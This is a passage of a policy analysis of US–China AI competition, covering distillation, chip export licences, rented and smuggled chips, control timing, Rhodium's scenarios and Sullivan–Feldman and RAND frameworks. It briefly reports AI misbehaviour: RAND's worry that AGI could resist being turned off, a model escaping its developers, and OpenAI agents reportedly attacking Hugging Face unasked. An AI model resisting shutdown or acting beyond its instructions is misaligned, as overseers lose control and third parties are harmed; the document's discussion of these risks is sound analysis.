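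ChinaTalk estimates that without copying of any kind, China would be 13 to 14 months behind instead of six to seven. It builds on work by the Institute for Progress (IFP), the think tank that also estimated how much computing power China rents. The calculation has four steps:

1. Epoch's average puts Chinese models about seven months behind.
2. The top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Judging by how AI has improved with compute in the past, IFP expects such an advantage to produce a lead of about 13 months.
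3. IFP estimates, partly from experiments by DeepSeek, that distillation wins back about 6.5 of those months.
4. ChinaTalk adds the 6.5 months to the observed seven.

The second step is very sensitive to the compute ratio. If 16 times the compute gives a 13-month lead, each doubling adds a little over three months. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* puts US compute at only five times China's. At IFP's conversion rate, that would produce a lead of seven and a half months, roughly what Epoch observes, and would leave almost nothing for distillation to explain. IFP's ratio is probably the better one here because it compares the leading laboratories, which build the models.

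The conversion is also uncertain. It implies that a year of progress is equivalent to about a 13-fold increase in compute. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown only about fourfold a year, so better algorithms have to account for the rest. If algorithms contributed less, a 16-fold compute advantage would amount to a lead of more than 13 months.

The evidence for the third step is thin. In one experiment, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent. But a company trying to build a frontier model from Claude's answers starts with a much stronger model than the one DeepSeek trained, and it often cannot see Claude's full reasoning.

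Adding ChinaTalk's two-month correction for unreleased models to the observed lag would raise the total to about 15 months. But if China is nine months behind after the correction, and compute alone would put it 13 months behind, copying makes up only four months, not 6.5.

Some researchers think people exaggerate the effect of distillation. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, says it gives a model a useful start in reasoning but is "far from being the primary driver" of Chinese progress. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* examined what three Chinese companies had reportedly done with Claude and found the likely impact "very mixed". But Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation, which is close to IFP's result. ChinaTalk's 13 to 14 months is therefore a reasonable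 guess, but much less certain than the seven-month figure it starts from.

Distillation is only one form of fast-following, and blocking it would leave most of the others open. ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", from cycling, because Chinese companies also benefit from published techniques, stolen secrets and training data that becomes cheaper a few months after American companies first buy it. Sometimes it helps to know that something is possible. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months despite limited public information.

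Anthropic's new defences against distillation may provide a better test of the estimate. The company says they have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, so if copying is worth half a year, China should fall noticeably further behind in 2027. But Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the defences, and resellers in China already sell access to Claude through foreign servers. Developers can also still see the code a model writes and the tools it uses, even when its reasoning is hidden. In the same season, the United States restricted remote access to chips, and Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, has reportedly delayed releases for lack of chips. Either measure could therefore explain a wider gap in 2027.

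### Licences, deliveries and rented chips

In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee released records showing that the Commerce Department had approved the export of about 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China. A licence permits a company to ship chips but does not require it to, and Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had told Congress in July that there had been very few deliveries, according to HeadTopics' *US-Exportgenehmigungen*.

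| Stage | Quantity | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 3,444,160 chips | December 2025 to May 2026 |
| Licences | 879,868 chips | By 11 May 2026 |
| Deliveries, according to Kessler | Very few | July 2026 |
| Nvidia's licensed sales to China | $2.4 billion | Quarter to 25 October 2026 |
| H200 chips waiting in Hong Kong | About 600,000 | November 2026 |
| H200 chips that Chinese companies obtained | About 10,000 each for several large companies | By November 2026 |

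The committee's records support Kessler. They list the orders as approved but "not shipped", according to Mathur (2026) in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*. Shepardson and Freifeld of Reuters had reported in May that about ten Chinese companies had clearance to buy the H200. None of the chips had arrived, mainly because Beijing was blocking imports.

Sales picked up after Kessler spoke. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) gives the figures in the last three rows of the table. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed H200 chips to China, but did not explain why. A researcher at CSET says in The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) that China had largely refused deliveries before then.

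The $2.4 billion sales figure is hard to reconcile with 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, because together they imply a price of $4,000 per chip, and an H200 normally costs tens of thousands of dollars. Nvidia may not have counted most of the chips as sales yet, or the reported number of chips may be too high. It is safer to say that large numbers of chips were waiting at the border than that 600,000 were delivered.

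China has other ways to get American computing power. 80,000 Hours reports that in 2026 Chinese companies bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards, mostly designed for gaming, that fall just under the export limits. It also describes a smuggling network that moved or tried to move at least $160 million worth of chips, some with Nvidia's labels replaced by an invented brand's. Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, but some evidence suggests that enforcement works. After Malaysia began to require export permits for AI chips, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 per cent.

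According to 80,000 Hours, renting was the largest channel. Most of the rented chips were in Southeast Asia, though Tencent had a deal with the American company Oracle and ByteDance used a cluster in Norway. BIS had refused applications from ByteDance and Alibaba to send more than 1.1 million chips to data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. But until November 2026, a Chinese company could often rent the same kind of chip from someone else in those countries. The White House says Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned chips in Thailand.

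An H200 has about the same processing performance as an H100, and the smuggling estimate in Feith's testimony implied that China had the equivalent of about 2 million H100s at the end of 2025. Adding 600,000 H200s would have increased that total by about 30 per cent, which would shorten China's lag by a little over a month on IFP's conversion. A single laboratory that received most of the chips would gain more, but the overall effect is still far from the giveaway that Sullivan described. This also suggests that Nvidia's opponents should worry more about rented chips, which gave Chinese companies computing power without Beijing having to approve an import.

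### Whether Beijing wants AGI

Some Chinese companies want AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that it was his company's goal, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in 2025 that AGI would be only a step towards superintelligence. Such statements also attract researchers and investors, as they do in the United States. They do not commit the Chinese government to anything.

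Official Chinese statements are harder to interpret. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that handles many kinds of request. Translating the phrase as "AGI" every time can overstate the evidence that China is racing to build it.

The Washington Examiner's *AI export controls are needed to stop Chinese dominance* (2025) claims that AGI is "central" to Xi Jinping's AI strategy and that the Chinese government's AI Plus plan contains AGI-linked targets. The article, an argument for tighter controls by a retired US Air Force colonel, does not identify any of these targets. The plan's best-known targets, from August 2025, are for the adoption of smart devices and AI agents, which is supposed to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent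 by 2030.

Specialists mostly describe China's AI strategy as one of adoption. Chan told the House select committee on China that AI Plus and the 2017 national plan aim to put AI into manufacturing, healthcare, scientific research, education and government services. He added that China's armed forces and security agencies have long wanted AI too. JPMorganChase says the United States is betting on frontier capability, and China on scale and integration into physical systems. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander doubts that China's leaders believe in superintelligence at all.

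Chinese commentators make the same distinction. In *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), Xiang Ligang accepts that the gap between the best models "could persist for quite some time" but says China could match or beat the United States at making practical AI affordable. The article appeared in the Global Times, a state newspaper, which has an obvious reason to present China's focus on affordable AI as a choice even if a shortage of chips forced it.

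Beijing's treatment of the H200 is better evidence because it involved a sacrifice. A government that expected AGI within two years, and thought it would decide the balance of power, would probably have let in every chip it could get. Beijing instead protected its own chipmakers, which makes more sense if it expects a long competition. This evidence is not conclusive, because Chinese officials may have feared that Washington would cut off supplies again, and they knew that their companies could rent better chips abroad. They could also change their minds quickly, particularly after seeing what Mythos can do.

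The case for a crash programme to build AGI is much weaker if China is not running one. Beijing's intentions matter less to the case for chip controls, because Chinese companies pursuing AGI without the government's help still need chips, and so does a government that wants AI in every factory.

### A follower that depends on the leader

If China can copy an American breakthrough within about half a year, an American laboratory is unlikely to keep it exclusive for long. That weakens the argument that whoever builds AGI first could turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. But distillation works only on models that outsiders can use. If a company kept its best system in-house and used it to build the next one, Chinese companies would have to rely on theft, leaks and their own research. China's ability to copy quickly is therefore better evidence against a lasting lead in products than against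 the private feedback loop that Amodei describes.

Dependence on copying also means that China would slow down if the United States did. In *America First*, mtslive points out that people often claim both that China will overtake a cautious America and that it advances mainly by borrowing from American models. The two claims are hard to reconcile. If China slowed too, the lead that Amodei's pacing proposal relies on would last longer.

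ChinaTalk considers two ways the United States could slow down. If the government limited American companies' compute or their use of AI in research, they would lose much of their lead but probably not all of it. If companies kept building at full speed but held each model back for another six months of safety testing, Chinese companies would go without new models to copy for about as long. The two countries' relative position might barely change, and the true American lead could even grow. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate its own companies without first reaching an agreement with China.

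This conclusion is more convincing for a slowdown than for a stop. If American companies stopped improving their models for a year, Chinese companies might need six or seven months to catch up, and then they would have nobody to copy. If they then advanced at half their previous speed, they would finish the year two or three months ahead. Half speed is only a guess, since no Chinese company has had to lead yet.

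## How the value of chip controls changes with the arrival date

Strict chip controls help the United States most if AGI arrives after they have affected Chinese models but before Chinese factories have made up the shortage. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 study by the research firm Rhodium Group, estimates the compute gap between the two countries up to 2030 under strict and looser policies. It finds that strict controls give the United States a larger lead than looser ones in 2027 and at least as large a lead in 2030. Arguments for loosening controls therefore have to rely on other drawbacks of strict controls, or on AGI arriving after 2030.

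*US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, a brief from the law and economics centre ICLE, explicitly argues that controls are worthwhile if transformative AI comes within two or three years, but may mainly reduce Nvidia's sales if it takes ten or more. The brief quotes the chip analyst Dylan Patel, who expects the restrictions to make China win in the long run "unless AI does something in the short-term". Testing this argument requires knowing how quickly controls take effect, how fast Chinese chip output is growing and how much of that growth the controls caused.

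### How long controls take to work

A ban on chip sales to a country takes roughly one to two years to affect its new models, because a company needs perhaps 6 to 12 months to buy and install chips, then 6 to 18 months to develop a model on them. The resulting shortage takes less time to affect the running of existing models.

Limits on renting can work faster still, because a customer can lose chips it is already using. Under BIS guidance of 1 December 2026, some data-centre operators must get permission by 17 February 2027 to keep serving Chinese companies, according to Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*. Zhipu had expected to release its GLM-5.5 model in November, and one source told Reuters the new rule could delay it into early 2027 or later. A person familiar with Moonshot said its major releases, now about six months apart, could be more than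 a year apart if it lost all its overseas computing power. American companies were also blocking distillation. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Lin that this would hurt Chinese developers sooner than the limits on renting, which would mainly affect the large training runs behind flagship models.

Controls on chipmaking machines take several years to have an effect. China has been unable to buy extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines since 2019, yet its main chipmaker, SMIC, was selling 7-nanometre chips by July 2022 at the latest. The controls had a clearer effect on volume. ICLE cites an estimate that they held SMIC's 7-nanometre output to the low tens of thousands of wafers a month, instead of the hundreds of thousands it had planned. If Washington adopted new machine controls at the end of 2026, they would probably start to reduce chip output late in the decade and affect AI models a year or two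 later. Controls on high-bandwidth memory and chip-design software take effect faster than machine controls but more slowly than controls on finished chips.

These lags make new controls less useful if a breakthrough comes very soon. If a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives early in 2027, as one of the AI Futures Project's estimates suggests, controls adopted in late 2026 could do little to affect the models China has by then. They could still limit how many copies of a powerful model China could run afterwards, but that is a smaller benefit than keeping China from building the model.

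### What Chinese factories can make

McGuire, the former NSC official, says in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that the measure that matters is the total computing power a country produces, which is the quality of its chips multiplied by their quantity, and China is short of both.

The best-known figure for quantity comes from a leaked transcript that DeepSeek has not confirmed. In it, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, tells investors in May 2026 that Huawei can make about 750,000 AI chips that year for all of China's AI companies. He had wanted 200,000 to train a frontier model and got 16,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. He reportedly expected the shortage to last about three years, until slightly before the earliest date implied by Allen's estimate of five to ten years from January 2025.

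Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* cites an estimate by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, that Huawei's Ascend 950 is about half as powerful as Nvidia's H100 from 2022. At that ratio, Huawei's yearly output of 750,000 chips equals about 375,000 H100s. In April, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated that Chinese companies had access to the equivalent of about 2.8 million H100s, though the estimate was meant to be accurate only to within a factor of ten. A year of Huawei's output would add about 13 per cent to that total. American companies, meanwhile, are buying much better chips. Feith told the Senate that Nvidia's best were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027.

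Low yields limit China's output of both 7-nanometre chips and high-bandwidth memory. CNAS estimates that only 26 per cent of SMIC's 7-nanometre chips work, compared with 90 per cent at TSMC. CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, has started producing a type of high-bandwidth memory that South Korean companies first shipped in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. If SMIC raised its yield to 52 per cent, it would double its output of working chips without buying new machines. *Two Can Play at That Game*, a pseudonymous newsletter (Jordamøn, 2026), says SMIC also planned to double its 7-nanometre capacity in 2026. Rapid growth in output is therefore plausible, though Chinese chips would remain well behind Nvidia's.

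Market shares are a poor measure of this growth because the domestic share also rises when foreign supply falls. The bank UBS expects Chinese companies to supply nearly 90 per cent of the country's AI processors in 2028, up from 40 per cent in 2025, but this forecast is compatible with a severe shortage. If China gets 40 units of computing power from its own chips and 60 from foreign ones, and foreign supply then falls to 4 units, the domestic share rises to 91 per cent without any increase in Chinese production.

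### Whether the controls caused self-reliance

China was trying to replace foreign chips long before 2022. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, cites a national chip fund from 2014 and the Made in China 2025 plan from 2015. In CSIS's *Blocking China’s Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security*, Allen quotes the plan's aim for semiconductors, "replacement of imports with Chinese-made products", and argues that Washington had no realistic chance of persuading Beijing to drop it.

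The controls did not start this policy, but they could still have made it work better. For years, Chinese companies resisted official pressure to buy Chinese chips because foreign ones were better. The armed forces resisted too. Allen cites a review of 21,088 military contracts from 2020 in which every purchase of AI chips specified American products. The government wanted domestic chips to meet 70 per cent of demand by 2025, but they met only about 30 per cent.

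The controls gave buyers in China their own reason to switch to Chinese suppliers, since foreign supplies might disappear. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* describes this as the main effect of the controls. Before the controls, Chinese companies supplied about 10 to 15 per cent of the chipmaking equipment bought in China. That share rose from 25 per cent in 2024 to 35 per cent in 2025, above the official target of 30 per cent. Much of the gain was probably in equipment for older kinds of chip, which would mean the totals overstate China's progress on AI chips.

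The best causal evidence comes from earlier controls, which BIS imposed in 2007 on exports to China of goods that could help China's armed forces. BIS had drafted a list of 77 product categories and then removed 18. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese companies that had imported the restricted goods with companies that had imported only the goods BIS removed. Both groups had bought similar kinds of American technology, but only the first lost access to it.

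The affected companies' research spending rose by 49 per cent and their patent applications by 41 per cent, relative to the comparison group. Patent applications related to the restricted goods more than quadrupled among their Chinese suppliers. The effects appeared quickly and grew over time.

The study is good evidence that denial can stimulate research in the target country, but weaker evidence that the research succeeds. Companies can file many patents without producing a competitive product, and an EUV machine is far harder to copy than most of what BIS restricted in 2007. BIS also chose which goods to remove partly by their military importance, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Liu and colleagues used several statistical methods to reduce that problem.

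The policy question in late 2026 is how much more tightening would add to China's existing drive for chip self-reliance. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* argues that it would add little, because Beijing expects Washington to cut it off eventually and will keep subsidising its chipmakers even during a pause. That argument is convincing for the Chinese government but less so for Chinese companies, which could get around official pressure to buy domestic chips by renting Nvidia's abroad. Once renting became harder, Alibaba said it would increasingly train its Qwen models on its own chips. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back* reports that the new rule is turning home-grown chips from a back-up plan into a priority. Further tightening probably speeds up self-reliance, though by less than the 2022 controls did.

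### Rhodium's two policies

Rhodium Group compares the computing power installed in the United States with all the computing power Chinese firms can use, including what they rent abroad. In its transactional policy scenario, President Trump lets Chinese companies rent American chips through the big American cloud providers. In its strict policy scenario, the administration and Congress enforce the limits on remote access, stop smuggling and withdraw the licences for H200 sales. Rhodium projects two outcomes for 2030 under each policy, depending on how fast China expands its own chip production.

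| Policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030, weak Chinese chip growth | Gap in 2030, strong Chinese chip growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7x | 5x | 3x |
| Strict | 12x | 17x | 5x |

The transactional policy still requires Washington to close the "back doors" of smuggling and unregulated renting, so it is stricter than the situation before November 2026, when Chinese companies could rent from almost anyone. The table compares two ways of managing access, and neither row represents that earlier situation.

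The 12x figure assumes very effective enforcement. Hindustan Times cites estimates by the Institute for Progress that rented chips provide nearly a quarter of China's AI computing power and smuggled chips another fifth. If China lost both, a 6x gap would become about 11x. But smuggled chips already in China would keep working, so reaching 12x in 2027 also requires rapid growth in American computing power.

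Rhodium Group thinks a muddle between the two policies is most likely, and the events of November 23 fit that forecast. The Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List, and Nvidia reinstated Huang as chief executive after pressure from Trump. In *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, ChinaTalk calls the remote-access rule a landmark but doubts that Commerce will enforce it.

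### A breakthrough in 2027 or 2030

If the breakthrough comes in 2027, strict chip controls give the United States a 12x advantage instead of 7x. Growth in Chinese chip production hardly matters by then, because factories cannot expand that fast.

If the breakthrough comes in 2030, the result depends on whether strict controls change Chinese chip growth. If they don't, strict controls give 17x instead of 5x when that growth is weak, a larger benefit than in 2027, and 5x instead of 3x when it is strong.

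Now suppose that strict controls are the only reason for China's strong growth, and that its growth would have been weak if it could rent American chips. The comparison is then 5x against 5x, so strict controls bring no gain. This is the worst case for them in the table, and even here the United States is no further behind than it would have been without them.

The worst case also rests on a strong assumption, that Beijing would relax its push for self-reliance once Chinese companies could rent American chips. In 2026 Beijing held up American chips that it could have bought, and Rhodium Group expects it to "stay the course" on self-reliance under the muddled policy too. If China's domestic chip supply grows quickly whatever Washington does, loosening controls adds rented chips to that supply, and the gap falls to 3x.

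Judging by these figures, controls on chipmaking equipment appear to become more important the later AGI arrives. Under strict enforcement, the 2030 ratio is 17x if Chinese chip growth is weak and 5x if it is strong. According to ICLE, the technology writer Ben Thompson would tighten equipment controls and drop those on finished chips. This would have almost no effect if AGI arrived in 2027, but it targets what matters most in 2030. Someone unsure of the date could want both, since chip controls work in the years before equipment controls take effect.

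### From ratios to months

A ratio of 12 to 7 sounds large, but it amounts to only a few months if computing power is growing quickly. The conversion below is simple arithmetic and not part of Rhodium's study. If the computing power used in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year, a follower needs this long to reach the leader's present level:

months = 12 × log(ratio) ÷ log(5)

A 12x gap is then about 18.5 months and a 7x gap about 14.5, so strict controls add roughly four months to the gap in 2027. In 2030 they add about nine months if Chinese chip growth is weak under both policies, four if it is strong under both, and none if strict controls cause all of the strong growth.

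Strong growth in Chinese chipmaking might not depend on strict controls. Suppose it has a one-in-four chance under the transactional policy. Strict controls would have to raise that chance to about two in three before their expected gain was smaller for a 2030 arrival than for a 2027 one. The usual timing argument, that controls lose value the later AGI arrives, therefore holds only if Chinese chipmakers respond strongly to strict controls. With a small response, the value of strict controls rises with later arrival dates until at least 2030.

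The gain in 2027 is nearly five months if the follower's computing power quadruples each year, a rate that other estimates support, and about nine months if it only doubles. ChinaTalk avoids this conversion by modelling China's supply directly and estimating how much the remote-access rule delays China in reaching a given level. It finds a delay of a little over a month by the end of 2028 for every 10 percentage points of China's rented computing power that the rule stops. Stopping half would delay China by five or six months, counting only clusters large enough for frontier training. Four months is therefore a reasonable rough estimate, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

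A more serious problem with treating these months as a lead in AI is that Rhodium counts all of a country's installed chips, which are not all used for one training run. Companies use many of them to serve customers and divide the rest among rival laboratories. China could concentrate a smaller supply in one place, while the American total includes chips that no AI developer can use. Models are also released some time after the chips are installed, so a 12x gap during 2027 would mostly affect the models of 2028.

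At the Institute for Progress's rate of a little over three months of lead for each doubling of compute, increasing the compute advantage from 7x to 12x adds only about two and a half months to the capability lead. The lagging side could recover some of that through distillation, but the difference would still be noticeable next to a lag of about seven months.

### What the case for loosening needs

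In Rhodium's figures, strict controls never produce a smaller gap by 2030 than looser ones, so someone who wants looser controls can argue from later years. In the worst case for strict controls, both policies lead to a 5x gap in 2030, down from 12x three years earlier under strict controls and from 7x under the transactional policy. If each gap kept falling at its own rate, the gap in 2033 would be about 2x under strict controls and 3.6x under the transactional policy. Strict controls would have gone from a four-month advantage in 2027 to a four-month disadvantage in 2033.

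This extrapolation is rough, since China's fastest gains might come early, when so many of SMIC's chips are still defective. But it shows that Huang and his allies are right only if AGI arrives after about 2030 and access to American chips substantially slows China's own chipmakers. If Beijing pursues self-reliance equally hard under both policies, strict controls keep the larger gap even if AGI arrives in 2040.

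Washington could also let Chinese companies depend on chips rented from American cloud providers, then cut them off when a breakthrough looked close. It could not do this with chips they had bought. Miller, in *Jensen Huang or no Jensen Huang, China has an AI problem*, notes that some analysts saw renting as a source of leverage for this reason. Renting would also keep more revenue in American hands in the meantime. But officials would have to recognise the breakthrough in time, and they could not take back any models that Chinese companies had already trained.

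The other costs of strict controls do not depend on Chinese chips catching up. Federal Reserve researchers found that chip controls had reduced the market value of American companies by more than $150 billion, according to Lawfare. Lost sales can also reduce American research, though this matters little while Nvidia can sell its chips elsewhere. The Lawfare article proposes an industrial policy to support the affected companies, which would let the government keep strict controls.

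### What formal models add

Economists have modelled technology denial without reference to AGI, and their results help to separate the effects that people often run together.

Ma, Wang and Zhu's *Trade War and Technology Rivalry* models several countries in which trade spreads knowledge and companies choose how much research to do. In the model, American export controls slow technological progress in both the United States and China. China receives much less knowledge from abroad, and American companies do less research. This is consistent with the finding that Chinese companies did more research after 2007, because a company that loses access to foreign technology may do more research and still advance more slowly. An increase in Chinese patents therefore doesn't by itself show that the controls backfired.

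Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues (2025), in *Geopolitical Frictions and Technology Transfers*, ask when a technological leader should refuse to share technology that has both civilian and military uses. In their model, a leader and a follower each divide their resources between weapons (G) and consumer goods (X). With probability σ there is peace and each country keeps its own goods. Otherwise they fight over the combined total, and each wins a share equal to its share of the weapons. Country 1 therefore expects:

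σX₁ + (1 − σ) × G₁/(G₁ + G₂) × (X₁ + X₂)

Better technology lets the follower produce more goods, which increases the total the leader might win, but it also leads both countries to spend more on weapons. The leader does better by withholding the technology when the second effect is larger, which is more likely when conflict is likely and the follower is far behind.

The last condition is surprising, because Amodei thinks controls matter more when China is close. In this model, a follower that is far behind puts more of an improvement into weapons than one that is nearly level. However, the model covers a single period, and the follower cannot invent the technology itself. The model therefore leaves out a race to a breakthrough and the growth of China's own chip industry.

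*Technological Rivalry and Optimal Dynamic Policy in an Open Economy*, by Bai, Jin and Lu, does model policy over time. It finds that a government can gain by influencing how much research other countries do, in which industries and when. The foreign innovators in the model look ahead, as Chinese chipmakers presumably do. A chipmaker deciding whether to build a factory cares less about whether its customers can buy Nvidia's chips this year than about whether they will be able to in 2030. Loosening controls would then slow Chinese self-reliance only if Chinese companies believed the loosening would last. After the reversals over the H20 and H200, a new promise of access would probably not persuade many of them to cancel a factory.

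## Which policies survive a wrong forecast

Protecting American AI models from theft and keeping a channel open to Beijing for AI incidents are worth doing whether AGI arrives in 2028 or 2048. A state-run AGI project is a poor choice in either case, because it would probably start too late for 2028 and be enormously expensive by 2048. Chip controls are harder to judge. They extend the American lead by a few months if AGI comes by 2030, but if it comes after 2045, their downside depends mostly on whether China would have built its own chip industry anyway.

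### Sullivan and Feldman's eight worlds

In January 2026 *Foreign Affairs* published Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, the article that MacCarthy used at Brookings to argue for looser controls. Sullivan and Feldman write that Washington "does not need another prediction about the AI age" and should choose policies that hold up in several futures. They sort those futures with three questions:

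1. Will AI accelerate toward superintelligence, or level off for a long period with impressive but uneven abilities?
2. Will rivals find breakthroughs easy to copy, for example through theft or distillation, or hard, because the best models also depend on scarce hardware, data and expertise?
3. Is China racing to the frontier, or is it concentrating on adoption and planning to copy later?

With two possible answers to each question, there are eight worlds.

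| World | AI progress | Copying | China | Export controls | Mobilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | As tight as Washington can enforce | Consider a new Manhattan Project |
| Two | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | No specific advice | High research spending, but probably no Manhattan Project |
| Three | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Useful for buying time, or useless if China has its own chips | Race defensively; a single national champion adds little security |
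| Four | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | No specific advice | Holding back is more attractive, but risky |
| Five | Plateau | Hard | Racing | Keep them, without hindering American AI abroad | Long-term industrial policy, below emergency levels |
| Six | Plateau | Hard | Not racing | No specific advice | No emergency effort; time to work on safety |
| Seven | Plateau | Easy | Racing | Less useful, and possibly harmful | Public finance to spread American AI abroad |
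| Eight | Plateau | Easy | Not racing | No specific advice | A weaker case for public spending |

The advice differs most between World One and World Seven. In World One, the government would mobilise public money, work in military-style secrecy and perhaps use the Defense Production Act. Sullivan and Feldman leave open whether it should merge the laboratories or keep several competing. They would also explore an agreement with Beijing to limit development, but expect it to be fragile. In World Seven, secrecy achieves little because China copies everything quickly. The better policy there may be to publish safe versions of important models, or license them widely, so that other countries build on American systems. Publishing the weights of the best model could also be sensible, though in World One it could be a disaster.

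How easy AI is to copy can matter as much as whether superintelligence is coming. Sullivan and Feldman would keep export controls in World Five, where superintelligence isn't coming, but might find them useless in World Three, where it is. In World Three, the value of controls depends on why copying is easy. If China has a good supply of its own chips, American controls can't deprive it of them. If it relies on distillation and stolen know-how, it still needs chips to use what it takes, so controls slow it down.

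### What the framework leaves out

Sullivan and Feldman tell officials to pick the world they think most likely, test each policy against it, and then hedge against the most dangerous worlds. But they give no probabilities, so an official cannot tell how much to spend on hedging against World One. Suppose someone gives superintelligence a 50 per cent chance, hard copying 40 per cent and a racing China 30 per cent. World One, which combines all three, has a probability of 6 per cent if they are independent. The true figure would probably be higher, because Beijing would have a strong reason to race if superintelligence looked close. World One is still unlikely on these numbers, though much of the Washington debate takes it for granted.

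The yes-or-no answers also leave out a lot. Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months. Someone who expects AI to transform the economy over forty years would take that lag to mean that copying is easy, while someone who expects an intelligence explosion to be over in three months would think copying is hard. Sullivan and Feldman accept that each question could be a matter of degree, but their advice is for the extremes.

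For anyone choosing between policies, the most serious omission is the date when superintelligence arrives. Arrival in 2028 and arrival in 2045 both fall in the first four worlds, and the advice is the same for both. New controls on chipmaking machines could do almost nothing before 2028 but might matter a great deal in 2036. A Manhattan Project that started in 2027 would be too late if superintelligence arrived in 2028, and 18 years early if it arrived in 2045.

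The evidence of 2026 suggests World Four or World Eight, because copying was fairly quick and Beijing held up American chips at the border. Sullivan and Feldman give specific advice on export controls only for the four worlds in which China is racing, which leaves out World Eight. They point out that the controls can change which world applies, by making copying harder. If tighter controls also convinced Beijing that AGI was worth racing for, Washington could end up in World One partly because of its own policy.

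Sullivan doesn't seem to think the case for the controls depends on which world comes about. In *The Tech High Ground*, he writes that the contest with China "has no end date" and that relaxing controls on advanced computing would give up one of America's most decisive advantages (Sullivan, 2026). He also rejects the claim that the controls backfired. This position is hard to reconcile with his own account of World Seven, in which the controls might undermine the spread of American AI.

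In 2025, Nathan Labenz, the host of The Cognitive Revolution, asked Sullivan about the timing of AGI. Labenz expected the controls to limit China if AGI came soon, but he was less sure they would if AGI had not arrived by 2030, because China might build a chip industry in five years. Sullivan returned to his original reason for the controls, the military and intelligence value of the chips. That is a reason to want the controls whenever AGI arrives, but it leaves open whether they would still work.

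### RAND's five problems

Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND start from dangers instead of futures. They published *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* in February 2025, and Mitre (2025) summarised it for a Senate subcommittee the following month. He gave no date for AGI and argued that it was plausible enough, and its consequences serious enough, for the government to plan for it. He asked the senators what Washington would do if a laboratory announced a model that could do the work of a million elite programmers. The five problems are:

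1. Wonder weapons. AGI might suddenly give one country a decisive weapon, such as a cyberattack that disables the victim's ability to strike back in kind.
2. Systemic shifts. AGI might change the balance of power more gradually, for example by making it easier to find hidden forces. The armed forces that adopt it best would gain most.
3. Empowered nonexperts. AGI might coach amateurs through the steps of making dangerous weapons.
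4. Artificial entities. AGI might act independently and resist people's attempts to turn it off.
5. Instability. The race for AGI might itself cause a war, particularly if governments misjudge what their rivals can do.

The list is a useful check on Sullivan and Feldman, because a policy can suit the date AGI arrives and still address the wrong danger. Chip controls on China may help with wonder weapons and systemic shifts, but they do very little to stop an amateur from misusing an American chatbot, or an American model from escaping its developers. Mitre also warned in a June 2025 talk that progress on one problem can make another worse, according to NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). A state-run project is the clearest example, because it might get the United States to a wonder weapon first and would give China a reason to fear that outcome.

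The problems also start at different times. OpenAI's agents had already attacked Hugging Face without being asked to, so a milder form of the fourth problem exists without AGI. Mitre wanted the government to write plans in advance for a loss of control and for a Chinese breakthrough. A few officials can write such plans, and keeping them unused until 2045 would cost almost nothing.

### Six policies at two dates

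The judgements in this table are this report's own, not Sullivan and Feldman's or RAND's. They combine the evidence on each policy with some guesswork. "National project" here means a state-run one.

| Policy | Gain if AGI comes by 2030 | Cost if AGI comes after 2045 | Reversible? | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bans on chip sales | Roughly four months of extra lead, perhaps nine at most | Two decades of lost sales and influence | Legally yes, commercially only in part | The ban is a reasonable hedge if Beijing would seek self-reliance anyway, and a costly one if it would not. |
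| Controls on chipmaking tools | Little from new controls, more from existing ones | Lost sales for American, Dutch and Japanese firms, and stronger Chinese rivals | Yes, but slowly | Washington can lift a control later, but it cannot recall a machine from a Chinese factory. |
| Remote-access rules | Up to about six months of delay for China by the end of 2028 | Lost cloud revenue and friction with countries that host data centres | Yes, in both directions | The chips stay outside China, so Washington can change access as the evidence changes. |
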